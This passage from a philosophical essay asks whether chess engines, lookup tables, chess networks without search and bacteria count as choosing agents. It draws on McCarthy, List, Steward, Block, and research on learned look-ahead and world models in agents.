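Likewise, if we disconnect the engine's output and enter B by hand, the game goes on from there, so the engine can play B but won't. McCarthy points out that this sense of "can" depends on a part's position in the system, not on what is inside it. For people, the answer also depends on where we disconnect the output. If we disconnect it at the joints, a man can jump over a building, since some sequence of joint movements would take him over. If we disconnect it at the nerves leading to the muscles, he can't do that, but he can ride a unicycle without ever having learned. If we disconnect it at an imaginary organ of will, he can't dial the President's private number, because he doesn't know it. McCarthy concludes that there is no single best notion of "can" and that people use several, sometimes in one sentence.

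In a simpler reply on the blog, McAllester suggests that it is true to say the computer could move a pawn if "could" means that the move is legal. Having options in this sense is compatible with selecting one deterministically. As far as McAllester can tell, a person who hasn't decided yet is in the same situation as a chess computer that hasn't finished calculating.

One reader objected that a thrown rock would then have free will, since it has the "option" of flying in various directions and "chooses" one because of the angle and speed of the throw. One answer is that the engine contains a list of legal moves and its output depends on what is in the list. If we delete A, the engine plays B. A rock contains no such list. This answer is more convincing than saying that chess has rules defining the legal moves and rocks don't, since anybody could write rules for rocks. The objection does count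 against defining free will as merely having options, but not against McAllester's description of the program, in which the machine "considers" the moves and "works out" their consequences. McCarthy deals with the same problem by giving free will two aspects, an external one (what the agent can achieve) and an introspective one (the agent's knowledge of what it can achieve), which a rock lacks.

Yudkowsky's reachability labels are one way for a machine to have this knowledge. A planning program with a route from San Jose to San Francisco and another from San Francisco to Berkeley labels Berkeley reachable from San Jose before going anywhere. It has to label its own actions as reachable before it has chosen one, because otherwise it has nothing to search. Yudkowsky therefore reads "I could do X" as "I could do X if I wanted to". In this sense, someone could jump off a cliff even if it is physically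 impossible that they will, because the state of their brain means they will never choose to. He separates this from the "could" in "I could have a heart attack at any time", which is about probability, not about what the speaker could do if they wanted to.

These accounts can disagree about whether the engine could have won a particular game. Suppose that B begins a forced checkmate twelve moves long, but the engine looks only eight moves ahead. By McCarthy's test of disconnecting the output, the engine could have won, because the right sequence of moves would have done it. By Yudkowsky's account, it could not have, because its search never labelled the checkmate as reachable. McCarthy's answer is useful for studying the position, and Yudkowsky's for studying the engine. The selection definition requires Yudkowsky's sense of "could", because an agent can't rank a future it has not predicted.

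Yudkowsky also says that nobody can write a decision algorithm that works by directly outputting the only action it can output. In his view, the algorithm has to suppose that it takes each of several actions and extrapolate what would follow. This is too strong if it applies to anything that produces good moves, because a program can store the answers, though someone has to work them out at some point.

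According to McCarthy, the computer scientist Gary Drescher contrasts situation-action laws, which go straight from a situation to an action, with a "prediction-value paradigm", in which a system predicts the results of its possible actions and assigns values to them. A choice machine, or "choice system", works in the second way. McCarthy thinks this idea corresponds pretty well to his own simple free will, although Drescher makes it part of a more elaborate theory. The ordinary thermostat is a situation-action device, while the forecasting thermostat and the chess engine are choice machines, as is a person, at least when deliberating. A system can be a choice machine even if physics allows only one future.

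### A description without choice

The philosopher Christian List agrees that a deterministic system can have alternatives, but he still denies that a chess computer makes choices. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions for free will:

1. Intentional agency: the system can act in a goal-directed way, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has different courses of action to choose from.
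3. Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

The third condition involves two counterfactuals. List's intention to vote "yes" in a committee makes his arm go up, because he wouldn't raise it without the intention, and he still would if he had the same intention in slightly different circumstances. He means the conditions to match distinctions that judges draw, such as the one between planning a crime and doing harm while sleepwalking.

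The chess engine seems to meet the conditions on this list fairly well. It represents the board, has an objective function (List's term for the criterion) and has legal moves to choose from. The moves it plays also vary systematically with its scores. For example, if we change the score of the first reply to B from 2 to 4, B is worth 4 and the engine plays B.

List excludes the chess computer because he thinks its behaviour can be explained equally well without reference to choice or alternatives. One can treat the computer as a deterministic system whose states are the possible configurations of the board, with a rule that takes each configuration to exactly one next configuration. To speak of choice as well would credit the machine with richer cognitive capacities than it plausibly has. He says the same about thermostats. He thinks people are different because economists, historians and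 everyone else would hardly know where to begin in explaining human behaviour if they couldn't describe people as choosing.

List has changed the wording of his test. In the first version of the paper, from late 2024, a system had free will only if it was "explanatorily indispensable" to view it as a choosing agent. By March 2025, this view only had to be "explanatorily superior" to the alternatives, and according to the abstract of the August 2025 version, List looks for "good explanatory reasons". The change matters for the engine because it is very hard to show that a description is indispensable, whereas a superior description only has to be better than its rivals.

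List himself questions in a footnote whether the rival description is as good. If defining the rule that takes each position to the next requires the objective function, then arguably the description hasn't eliminated choice. He doesn't pursue the point, but it is worth trying to write the rule down.

One could write the rule as a list that gives the next position for every possible position. Legal chess positions number more than $10^{40}$, so nobody could write or read this list, and it wouldn't explain anything anyway. One could also write the rule as a formula. For an engine that uses minimax, the shortest formula anyone is likely to find is the one for $V(s)$ given earlier, which contains the objective function, the legal moves and the results of moves that the engine will not make. This formula omits the word "choose" but keeps everything the word stood for. Or one could describe the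 circuits, without mentioning scores or moves. That description would leave out choice, but so would a description of a person's neurons, and List does not accept that as a reason to deny that people choose. He argues that neural states are too fine-grained to be what one changes in order to change an action systematically. The same is true of the engine's circuits, since anyone who wants the engine to play differently changes the scoring function.

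A defender of List could reasonably reply that a system doesn't make choices just because the rule describing it mentions an objective function. A physicist who describes a ball rolling downhill also needs a function, the one that gives the ball's potential energy at each height, and nobody concludes that the ball is choosing. I agree, but the engine computes the scores of positions it never enters, and its move depends on them, whereas the ball contains no record of the slopes it didn't roll down. This difference is inside the two systems, so one can miss it by asking only which description best explains their behaviour.

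It also matters who is explaining the program's move. McCarthy imagines superhuman Martians who predict a chess program's move by following the electronics. Somebody with less computing power could run the program on a second computer. A human chess player may only be able to rule out the disastrous moves, leaving two that the program might play. The player therefore has a practical need to think of the program as having options, and the Martians don't, although the program is the same. List accepts that practical limits count, since he says an AI system may qualify if it is so complex that other explanations are infeasible. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that the philosopher Frank Martela applied the conditions of Dennett and List to two agents powered by language models and found that they met all three. If both verdicts stand, List's view has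 the odd consequence that a largely opaque system makes choices but one that lists its options and scores them in readable code does not.

List has a way to avoid this. In the 2025 version, he suggests that a good explanation in terms of choice may indicate that a system can choose without being what its choosing consists in, just as a driving licence indicates that somebody can drive. But no one needs to see the licence after watching that person drive. Likewise, we don't need this indicator for the chess engine, because we can look at its code and see that it compares options.

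Much of the disagreement may be over the term "free will", which List is reluctant to apply to such a simple machine. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, cites 2015 work by Shepherd showing that people ascribe free will to robots only if they presume that the robot is conscious. List regards consciousness as neither necessary nor sufficient for free will, and the selection definition doesn't mention it either.

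### Possibility at two levels

List explains how a deterministic system can have alternatives quite differently from McCarthy. List thinks it isn't enough that someone would have done otherwise *if they had tried*. An agent with a deep obsession may be psychologically incapable of trying anything else. Most people would say that this agent couldn't do otherwise, even though they would have succeeded if they had tried. The same objection applies to Yudkowsky's "if I wanted to". List therefore requires that the agent can act differently, without any such "if", and he argues that this is compatible with determinism because possibility depends on the level of description.

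Suppose the world could be in either of two exact physical states, $x$ or $y$. The laws take $x$ to a state in which the agent has coffee and $y$ to one in which the agent has tea, so each physical history has only one continuation. Suppose also that a psychologist, who describes the world in less detail, counts $x$ and $y$ as the same psychological state, $X$. Then $X$ can lead to either coffee or tea, so psychological histories can branch even though physical ones don't. In List's terms, each physical state maps to one agential state, but several physical states can map to the same one, so determinism at the physical level doesn't imply determinism at the agential level.

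Another example is an engine with a time limit, whose state we describe as "this position, with three minutes left". Depending on how warm the processor is and what else the computer is doing, the engine may finish searching to depth 20 and play B, or run out of time at depth 19 and play A. The exact physical state determines which move it plays, but the coarse description fits both, so at that level of description the engine can play either.

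But things that don't choose can also have branches of this kind. A weather forecaster's description of the sky, for example, leaves open whether it will rain. List (2023) recognises this in *Agential possibilities* when he discusses randomness in the brain, writing that agency requires forks among which we can choose, not merely different outcomes of a random process. So branching alone can't make a possible future an option. Something has to choose between the branches, and for that List relies on the same theories of behaviour in which agents consider alternatives and pick one.

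It is also unclear how much to include in the coarse description. If the engine's state includes the scores 3, 5, 2 and 9 and the minimax rule, then only A can follow, even at the level of moves and scores. A person's agential state presumably includes their preferences. List reports that he dislikes alcohol and always orders a soft drink, so his friends can predict what he will have, but he insists that he could still order something else. That seems right, but the natural explanation is that he would order wine if he felt like it, and he considers that kind of conditional too easy. He would have to say instead that, according to our best theory of behaviour, he could order wine even given his tastes. This is a claim about psychology that could turn out to be false.

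Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, attacks the account more directly. List had said that a critic could refute him by showing that physical determinism makes it impossible to do otherwise at the agential level. Gebharter argues that it does, using a simple probabilistic model built on assumptions he thinks List must accept. Philosophers still dispute whether List's approach works, but the answer matters little for comparing people and engines. If it works, deterministic people and deterministic engines can both have alternatives. If it fails, neither can in List's sense, but both still can in McCarthy's.

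### Settling whether to have coffee

Many philosophers have argued that determinism threatens *free will*. Helen Steward makes the stronger claim that it rules out agency altogether, a view she calls agency incompatibilism. As List explains her argument, to act is to settle something that was not settled before. When he chose coffee over tea, he settled that he would have coffee. If the state of the universe long before his birth had already fixed that choice, he had nothing left to settle. On this view, nobody acts in a deterministic universe. Steward holds that people do act, so she rejects determinism.

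On Steward's argument, the engine is not an agent, because the program, the position and the contents of memory had fixed the move before the calculation began, so the calculation settled nothing. One can reply that the calculation does settle the move, since no move comes out without it. This uses "settle" in a weaker sense than Steward's, and the dispute is largely about whether the weaker sense is enough for agency. Karin Boxer has defended an account of agency on which an agent need not close off possibilities that were open before. List finds this account watered down and shares Steward's intuition that agents make real choices. He cites studies suggesting that many ordinary people also feel a tension between determinism and the sort of agency that involves choice, though he says the evidence isn't conclusive. In a survey he also cites, nearly 60 per cent of the professional philosophers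 described themselves as compatibilists, who think that free will and determinism are compatible.

Even if Steward is right, her view separates people from programs only if human choices are open in the way she requires and no program's choices could be. Physics has not settled whether human choices are open in this way. On the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, when a uranium atom decays is truly random, but on the interpretation of Louis de Broglie and David Bohm, hidden variables fix it in advance. If the deterministic interpretation is correct and applies to everything, neither people nor chess engines meet Steward's requirement.

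The part about programs is false as it stands, because programs are usually deterministic but don't have to be. A reader of the blog post on McAllester asked about a chess program that chooses at random when several moves tie for the highest score. Most programs imitate randomness with a deterministic formula, but an engineer could easily attach a piece of uranium and a detector instead. Suppose moves A and B are both worth 3, and the engine plays A if the detector registers an odd number of decays in the next second and B if the number is even. If decay is truly random, nothing in the past fixes the engine's move.

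Steward could fairly object that the uranium settled the move, not the engine. But her own account faces the same objection, which philosophers call the luck problem. If a random event in someone's brain tips them towards coffee, their choice seems to be a matter of luck, and it is hard to see how they controlled it. Steward needs to explain what makes an undetermined event in a brain the person's own doing. The explanation might be that the event occurs within a process that weighs up alternatives in the light of what the person values. But a program can also weigh up alternatives, with a random event in the middle of the process. If the explanation relies instead on something that no program could have, then that thing separates people from programs, rather than indeterminism alone.

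## Programs that play well without looking ahead

Two programs play noughts and crosses. The first works like a small chess engine that always searches to the end of the game. The second looks up each move in a stored list, which a programmer made by running the first program on every position and recording the move it chose. This was a small job because players can reach only 5,478 positions, counting the empty board and finished games. The two programs make identical moves, so an opponent who sees only the board can't tell which one is playing.

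McCarthy uses two programs that behave alike to show why his criterion for free will is internal structure. In his view, only the program that looks ahead chooses.

The difference in structure matters if the rules change so that three in a row loses. The programmer only has to swap the first program's scores for a win and a loss. Because that program works out each move afresh, it then avoids completing a row whenever it can. The second program has no scores to swap, so the programmer has to replace the entry for every position where the right move has changed. If the programmer misses a position with two noughts in a row and the third square free, the program will still complete the row there.

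McCarthy also gives a real example. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist best known for the Unix operating system, built programs that play chess endings with five or fewer pieces by looking up positions in tables. The program that fills such a table starts from the checkmates and works backwards. It marks a position as won if some move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. It repeats this until it can mark no more positions, and the remaining positions are draws. Programmers have since extended these tables to seven pieces.

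Most endgame tables store a result for each position, not a move. A program that uses one has to look up the result of each legal move and play the best. It therefore compares futures when it chooses, although it looks up the predictions instead of computing them. McCarthy's verdict fits only a table that stores moves. A programmer could convert a table of results into a table of moves without changing how the program plays, yet on the process reading the program would stop being an agent. The conversion does remove an ability, so this distinction is less arbitrary than it sounds. If a tournament official forbids the best move, the program with stored results can still play the second best, but the one with stored moves has nothing to play.

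A perfect table of moves is a problem for anyone who thinks "optimal" is the essential word in the selection definition. Every move in the table is the best available, which no chess engine can guarantee in the middle of a game and no person can guarantee in most of life. On the true-optimum reading, the table is therefore an exemplary agent. But it compares nothing, so being optimal can't be what makes something a chooser.

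### A conversation from a table

The philosopher Ned Block made the same point about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that can keep up a typed conversation for an hour. A huge team of programmers has written out every hour-long conversation in which one party always replies sensibly, and the machine stores them all. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After the judge's second remark, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

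The judge would get replies as sensible as the programmers could make them, but Block held that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster and that any intelligence the judge detects belongs to the programmers. He was arguing against the view that being intelligent just means being disposed to give sensible answers. If he is right, intelligence also depends on how a system arrives at its answers.

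Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store far too many conversations. Block replied that a claim about what intelligence *is* has to hold for every possible machine, including those nobody could build. The noughts and crosses example supports the parallel claim about choosing without needing this reply, because both programs are easy to build.

### Whether the choosing happened earlier

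A defender of the table can say that the choosing happened earlier, when the first noughts-and-crosses program compared the squares, and that the table records its choices. People also decide in advance. Someone who lists on Sunday which days to take the bus, and then follows the list all week, has surely chosen to take the bus on Tuesday.

This is right about the person, but the person who follows the list also made it, and can remake it if the drivers go on strike. A different program made the table, and that program may no longer exist. The table can adapt only together with that program, just as the thermostat can adapt only together with its designers.

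The defence also makes agency depend on history. Suppose a faulty disk fills up with random entries that all happen to be correct. This is very unlikely, but the resulting table would be identical to the programmer's, although no selecting went into it. The defender would have to say that only one of the two identical tables makes choices. Origin does matter for some things, which is why a perfectly forged banknote is still not money. But the selection definition is about what a system does with its options and includes no condition about its origin.

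### The size of the table

Adlam and colleagues argue that looking up what to do in a table would be "infeasible in any complex setting", because the table would need an entry for every variation in the weather, the reliability of the bus, the timing and the agent's goals. If the commuter's situation has twenty features with ten possible values each, the table needs $10^{20}$ entries. A system with a partly filled table can only interpolate in a new situation, and this fails when features interact in ways that aren't obvious. Adlam and colleagues conclude that a rule which picks the best action across many circumstances must already contain a structure that predicts the outcome of each action.

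The first part of this argument establishes an important practical limit. If a system copes well with thousands of new situations, we can safely assume that it isn't just looking up its responses in a table. But this limit doesn't show that a big enough table could choose, or that tables are impossible in simple settings.

It also doesn't follow that every system without a table compares futures. The gadget by the front door, which lit up a picture of a bus when the chance of rain passed a threshold, is a counterexample once it has a second input. Let $p$ be the chance of rain and $q$ the chance of a late bus. With the figures used earlier, walking is worth $5-10p$ and the bus is worth $-4q$, so walking is better whenever

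$$10p-4q<5$$

A gadget that calculates the left-hand side and compares it with 5 gives the right advice for every combination of $p$ and $q$, including when there are roadworks. It stores three numbers and never calculates the value of walking or of taking the bus.

Adlam and colleagues could fairly reply that this is the same comparison with the terms rearranged, but the gadget has no separate value for walking. If the bus company shuts down and a neighbour offers a lift, a person who has worked out the value of walking can compare it with the value of the lift, whereas somebody has to design a new rule for the gadget.

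### A chess network without search

McCarthy conjectured that a program can't succeed at the full game of chess without comparing the consequences of its moves, as every successful program did when he wrote. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) tests how well a program can play without any explicit search.

Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and ran Stockfish 16, a very strong engine that searches ahead, on the positions. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position, estimating the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion scored moves and would have taken a single machine about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the score from the position and the move. Their largest network had 270 million parameters,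 the numbers that training adjusts. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted score, without examining the opponent's possible replies.

The program found the complete winning sequence in 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles. It can't have memorised most of the puzzles, because only 1.33 per cent of their starting positions were in the training data. It reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs.

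Ruoss and colleagues did give the program some help by having Stockfish choose the move when the network's top five all scored above 99 per cent. The network could not separate moves that all led to a near-certain win, so it might start on one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and sometimes fail to win at all. An engine that has found a checkmate in three moves avoids this problem because it has calculated which move brings the mate closer.

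A program that plays without search can still compare options, as the three versions that Ruoss and colleagues tested show. The puzzle scores below are for small networks with 9 million parameters.

| Version | What the network predicts | Move the program plays | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-value | The chance of winning after a given move | The one with the highest chance | 83.3% |
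| State-value | The chance of winning for the side to move in a given position | The one that leaves the opponent worst off | 77.5% |
| Behavioural cloning | Which move Stockfish would play | The most probable one | 65.7% |

The action-value version did best largely because it had far more training data, so the scores are weak evidence of which method is better. But the difference between the methods matters on the process reading. The first two programs have a list of options, a prediction for each and a ranking, so they meet the selection definition, even though each prediction is a single number, as the forecasting thermostat's were. The third program also ranks moves, but by how likely Stockfish is to play them. Nothing in its output represents what would happen next, which makes it the closest of the three to a lookup table.

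The network is still not a lookup table, and the claim that the selecting happened earlier fits it less well. Stockfish did a great deal of selecting before training began, and *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes the work of Ruoss and colleagues as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. But almost every new game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Stockfish had never chosen a move in those positions, so the network can't be repeating an earlier choice. It must be calculating something, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell what.

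### Future moves inside Leela

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether a different network, the one in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, looks ahead. The engine normally combines this network with search, but they studied the network alone, which produces a move after one pass through 15 layers. At every layer, the network has a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares, so an experimenter can change the values for one square at a time.

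From 900,000 chess puzzles, Jenner and colleagues kept about 22,500 that Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The researchers wanted to know whether the network already represents the rook move when it picks the knight move.

In their main experiment, they ran the network on a puzzle and then on a slightly altered position, chosen so that Leela's top move changed. They copied the values for one square from the second run into the first. If this made the probability of the right move much lower, the square must have held information that the network needed. For the square where the *third* move lands, the average effect of this change in the tenth layer was enough to cut that probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Apart from the altered square and the square where the first move lands,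 no other square had nearly as large an effect.

They found a component that often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Blocking that one connection, out of about 1.5 million, made the network do much worse on more than a tenth of the puzzles. They also trained a simple classifier to predict the third move from the network's internal values. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for an untrained copy of the network.

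This is good evidence that, in hard tactical positions, the network represents a future and that its choice of move depends on this representation. It is weaker evidence that the network selects among several futures, because Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether Leela compares several. A network that represents one line and plays the first move of that line is more like a guided missile on a calculated course than like an engine that compares A with B.

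Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, went on to look for other lines of play and found traces of moves up to the seventh, though the seventh was faint. Cruz argues that the network considers several sequences at once. When Cruz corrupted the squares that mattered to one sequence, the network often switched to the other. Comparing two futures would produce this switch, but so would two pattern detectors that each promote a move, where the stronger signal wins and nothing represents how good either outcome is. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could make the end of one line better or worse without changing the moves, and check whether the network's preference changes to match.

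Even a network that does look ahead may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would play if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the right move first but the network ended up playing another. The network showed the signs of look-ahead described by Jenner and colleagues in these puzzles too. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent of cases the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the network's internal values away from safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

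Leela's network also has a second output, which estimates who will win. In 97 per cent of these puzzles, this output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the network played, so the network had passed over the better future by its own estimate. When the network runs alone, the second output plays no part in choosing a move. To use it for that, somebody has to make each move on the board and run the network on the resulting position, which is roughly what Leela's search does. On the process reading, the full engine clearly qualifies as an agent, but whether the network alone does is still open.

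Chess may not be a special case. Sandmann and colleagues cite researchers who report planning inside networks trained on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a warehouse.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Examining networks one at a time is slow. Two theorems start instead from what a system can do, and they apply whatever the system is made of. Both show how an observer can recover a world model from the system's choices.

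Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, consider an agent that still does well after its surroundings change, even though it is only told what has changed and can't practise. An invented example shows how an observer can use the agent's choices to infer what it knows about its surroundings. The agent loses 1 point for carrying an umbrella and 4 for getting wet, so an ideal agent takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is above 1/4. On any day, a film crew may drench the street with artificial rain, with a probability $m$ that the agent knows. If the natural chance of rain is $r$, the total chance is $m+(1-m)r$. An observer raises $m$ from zero and finds that the agent starts taking the umbrella at $m=1/16$. The total must then be 1/4, so the observer can work out that $r$ is 0.2.

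Richens and Everitt prove a general version of this. If an agent chooses optimally under every change in a certain broad class, then for almost all decision problems, an observer who knows the agent's utilities can recover the whole network of causes that bear on them, including causes the agent never observes directly. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the observer may miss weak causal links. The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the surroundings, such as taking an umbrella, so it doesn't apply to moving a chess piece.

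*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents whose actions change their environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. The probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent receives a goal, which may be a sequence of up to $n$ steps or a choice between such sequences. It must be competent, meaning that its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. The theorem does not require it to have consistent preferences or to reason in any particular way.

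The method resembles an over/under bet. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 70 per cent of the time. An observer asks it to press a red or blue button and then push the door 100 times. If it presses red, its goal is for the door to open at most $k$ times. If it presses blue, its goal is for the door to open more than $k$ times. A competent robot presses blue when $k$ is 50 and red when $k$ is 90, and it changes from blue to red at around 70. The observer can infer the door's probability from the value of $k$ at which the robot changes buttons, without seeing it touch the door.

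Write $\theta$ for the true probability that a given action leads from one given state to another, and $\hat\theta$ for the observer's estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat\theta-\theta|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,\theta\,(1-\theta)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a true probability of 0.7 and an agent with $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07 with goals of 101 steps and 0.007 with goals of 10,001 steps. With the longer goals, even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent reveals the probability to within about 0.02. For a rare event with a true probability of 0.01, the bound for 101 steps and $\delta=0.1$ is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so a competent agent might not have learned that the event can happen.

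When $n=1$, the formula gives no bound, and a second theorem shows why. An agent that is optimal only for immediate results needs the right action for each target, and those actions don't determine any of the probabilities. By this standard, only an agent that can handle goals with several steps must have learned a world model.

Real agents perform less consistently across goals than the theorem assumes, so Richens and colleagues also ran an experiment in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error. This error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals, at about the rate the theorem suggests.

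The 2025 proof also assumes an agent that never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption for agents whose success rate is more than half the best possible, although the resulting estimates are less accurate. It also extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state of their environment.

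### Having a model and using it

Richens and colleagues state plainly that their theorem proves that a capable agent has a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They use "world model" in a weak sense, meaning that an observer can work out the probabilities from the agent's policy, its rule for acting. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply the term to everything from video generators to learned simulators, and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model.

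A lookup table shows how large this gap is. The table would list the best action for every combination of goal, state and stage of progress towards the goal. The theorem applies to this table too, so an observer could query it with the over/under questions, note where the answers switch, and recover an accurate model of the environment. The table therefore contains a world model in the sense of the theorem, but it doesn't compare anything. Similarly, a printed tide table contains information about the moon's motion that a reader could extract, but it doesn't calculate where the moon will be.

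Adlam and colleagues cite the 2025 theorem as an indication that a network trained on a structured environment must in effect be "employing" a causal world model. The theorem supports only the weaker claim that the network contains a world model. It also doesn't establish that this model is fully causal, since Richens and colleagues point out that their agents need not have learned which of two simultaneous features causes the other.

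The theorem supports more than the as-if reading. Leonard Savage proved in the 1950s that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues observe that those beliefs may have nothing to do with the real environment, and that one can assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts purely at random. Their method recovers the environment's true probabilities, so it shows what the agent has learned.

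Adlam and colleagues could combine the theorem with their point about size. A broadly capable agent must contain the information but can't store it as a list, because the number of possible goals grows very rapidly with their length. It must therefore store something compact and calculate its actions from that as needed. This is a good argument that such an agent does some work when it chooses. It also makes look-ahead likely, since running a model forward for each option is the most obvious way to calculate actions from it. But the gadget with two inputs also stores something compact and does some work, and it never assigns a value to either option. We have to examine a particular system's internals to find out which kind of work it does, as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela.

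The same holds for people. Richens and colleagues intend their result to cover any agent, natural or artificial, and they mention that people often handle new tasks with quick rules of thumb instead of deliberate planning. Someone who can find their way to any address in a city must have learned a lot about its streets, but this doesn't show that they compare routes before setting out.

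## A bacterium and purposes of its own

As far as biologists know, the bacterium *E. coli* finds food without comparing routes. Many biologists and philosophers still call it an agent, and many of them wouldn't call a chess engine one, even if it compares a million positions before each move. In their view, something is an agent because it has a purpose of its own, which the selection definition doesn't mention.

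An *E. coli* cell swims by rotating six to eight thin filaments called flagella. When they turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that drives the cell forward in a fairly straight "run". When they turn clockwise, the bundle flies apart and the cell "tumbles", which points it in a new direction without moving it far. According to *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria*, an average run lasts about a second and an average tumble about a tenth of a second when no chemical is influencing the cell. In a thin liquid, the new direction differs from the old one by 68° on average, compared with the 90° expected if it were completely random.

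*Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* explains that the cell detects changes in the concentration of food over time as it swims. The cell doesn't compare the concentrations at its front and back, so it can't point itself at the food. A chemical signalling system compares the present concentration of an attractant, such as a sugar, with that over the last few seconds. If the concentration has risen, the cell tumbles less, so its runs towards the food last longer than its runs away from it. Biologists call this behaviour chemotaxis.

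A simplified case shows why this is enough. Suppose a cell can swim only towards the food or away from it, and each tumble picks a direction at random. Suppose also that runs last 1.5 seconds on average towards the food and 1 second away from it. At 20 micrometres a second, one run each way moves the cell 30 micrometres closer and 20 micrometres back, a net gain of 10 micrometres in about 2.7 seconds, including two tumbles. The changes in concentration it has to detect can be tiny. *Theory for the optimal detection of time-varying signals in cellular sensing systems* reports that *E. coli* can sense gradients with a length scale of about 10,000 micrometres, in which a one-second run changes the concentration by only about 0.2 per cent.

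This is control without foresight, like the thermostat's, but the cell has no fixed target. It compares the present with the recent past, so the same rule works at very low and very high concentrations. Nothing known in the signalling system represents where the cell would end up if it tumbled or if it kept going. On the process reading, the bacterium therefore does not meet the selection definition.

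Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, say that a bacterium anticipates the results of its actions. They mean that it has an evolved automatism, inherited from ancestors that survived by behaving this way. The rule of swimming on while the sugar is rising helps the bacterium only if rising sugar usually keeps rising, and in that sense the rule contains a prediction. The gadget by the front door anticipates wet walks in the same sense. Jaeger and colleagues also say that a bacterium can get a new predictive model only through natural selection, so any trying out of alternatives happened over many generations and not inside the cell.

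### The norm of staying alive

The case for calling the bacterium an agent therefore has to rest on its criterion. The chess engine plays to win because somebody wrote its scoring function. If a programmer reverses the sign of every score, the engine plays to lose, and it is no better or worse off. A bacterium, by contrast, is always breaking down, and it lasts only as long as it takes in enough matter and energy to rebuild itself. If it swims away from the only sugar around, it starves and dies. Starving is a failure for the bacterium itself, whereas a lost game is a failure only by the standards of the people who play chess and write engines.

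Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, develop this idea into three conditions, which they consider necessary and jointly sufficient:

1. Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings.
2. Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
3. Normativity: it regulates this interaction by a norm that it generates itself.

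They test the conditions on five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if this benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

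The first condition rules out things that are units only because somebody treats them as one. A desk, a lamp and a pen make up a "workplace" for the person who works there, but nothing in them holds the workplace together. Barandiaran and colleagues think that the identity of a robot usually depends on an observer in a similar way. If every individual needed an observer to mark it off, that observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell stops this regress because it makes its own membrane. (Some researchers on goals hold that the observer's choice of frame matters even so.)

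It is harder to say what makes a system the active source of an interaction. Supplying the energy can't be the test, because a gliding bird is acting even though the wind does most of the work. Statistical measures of influence don't settle it either, since somebody who dives off a cliff and somebody who falls off move through the air in almost the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues propose instead that an agent changes the conditions of the interaction. If $S$ is the state of the system, $E$ the state of its environment and $Q$ the set of conditions under which they affect each other, then

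$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E)\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E)\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S),\quad p\subset Q$$

The first two equations are symmetrical, because each side affects the other. In the third, the system changes a subset $p$ of the conditions over some period $T$. For example, the diver's leg muscles replace standing on solid ground with falling through the air. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that this account is incomplete, partly because a modeller can often choose what to count as a condition and what as an ordinary variable.

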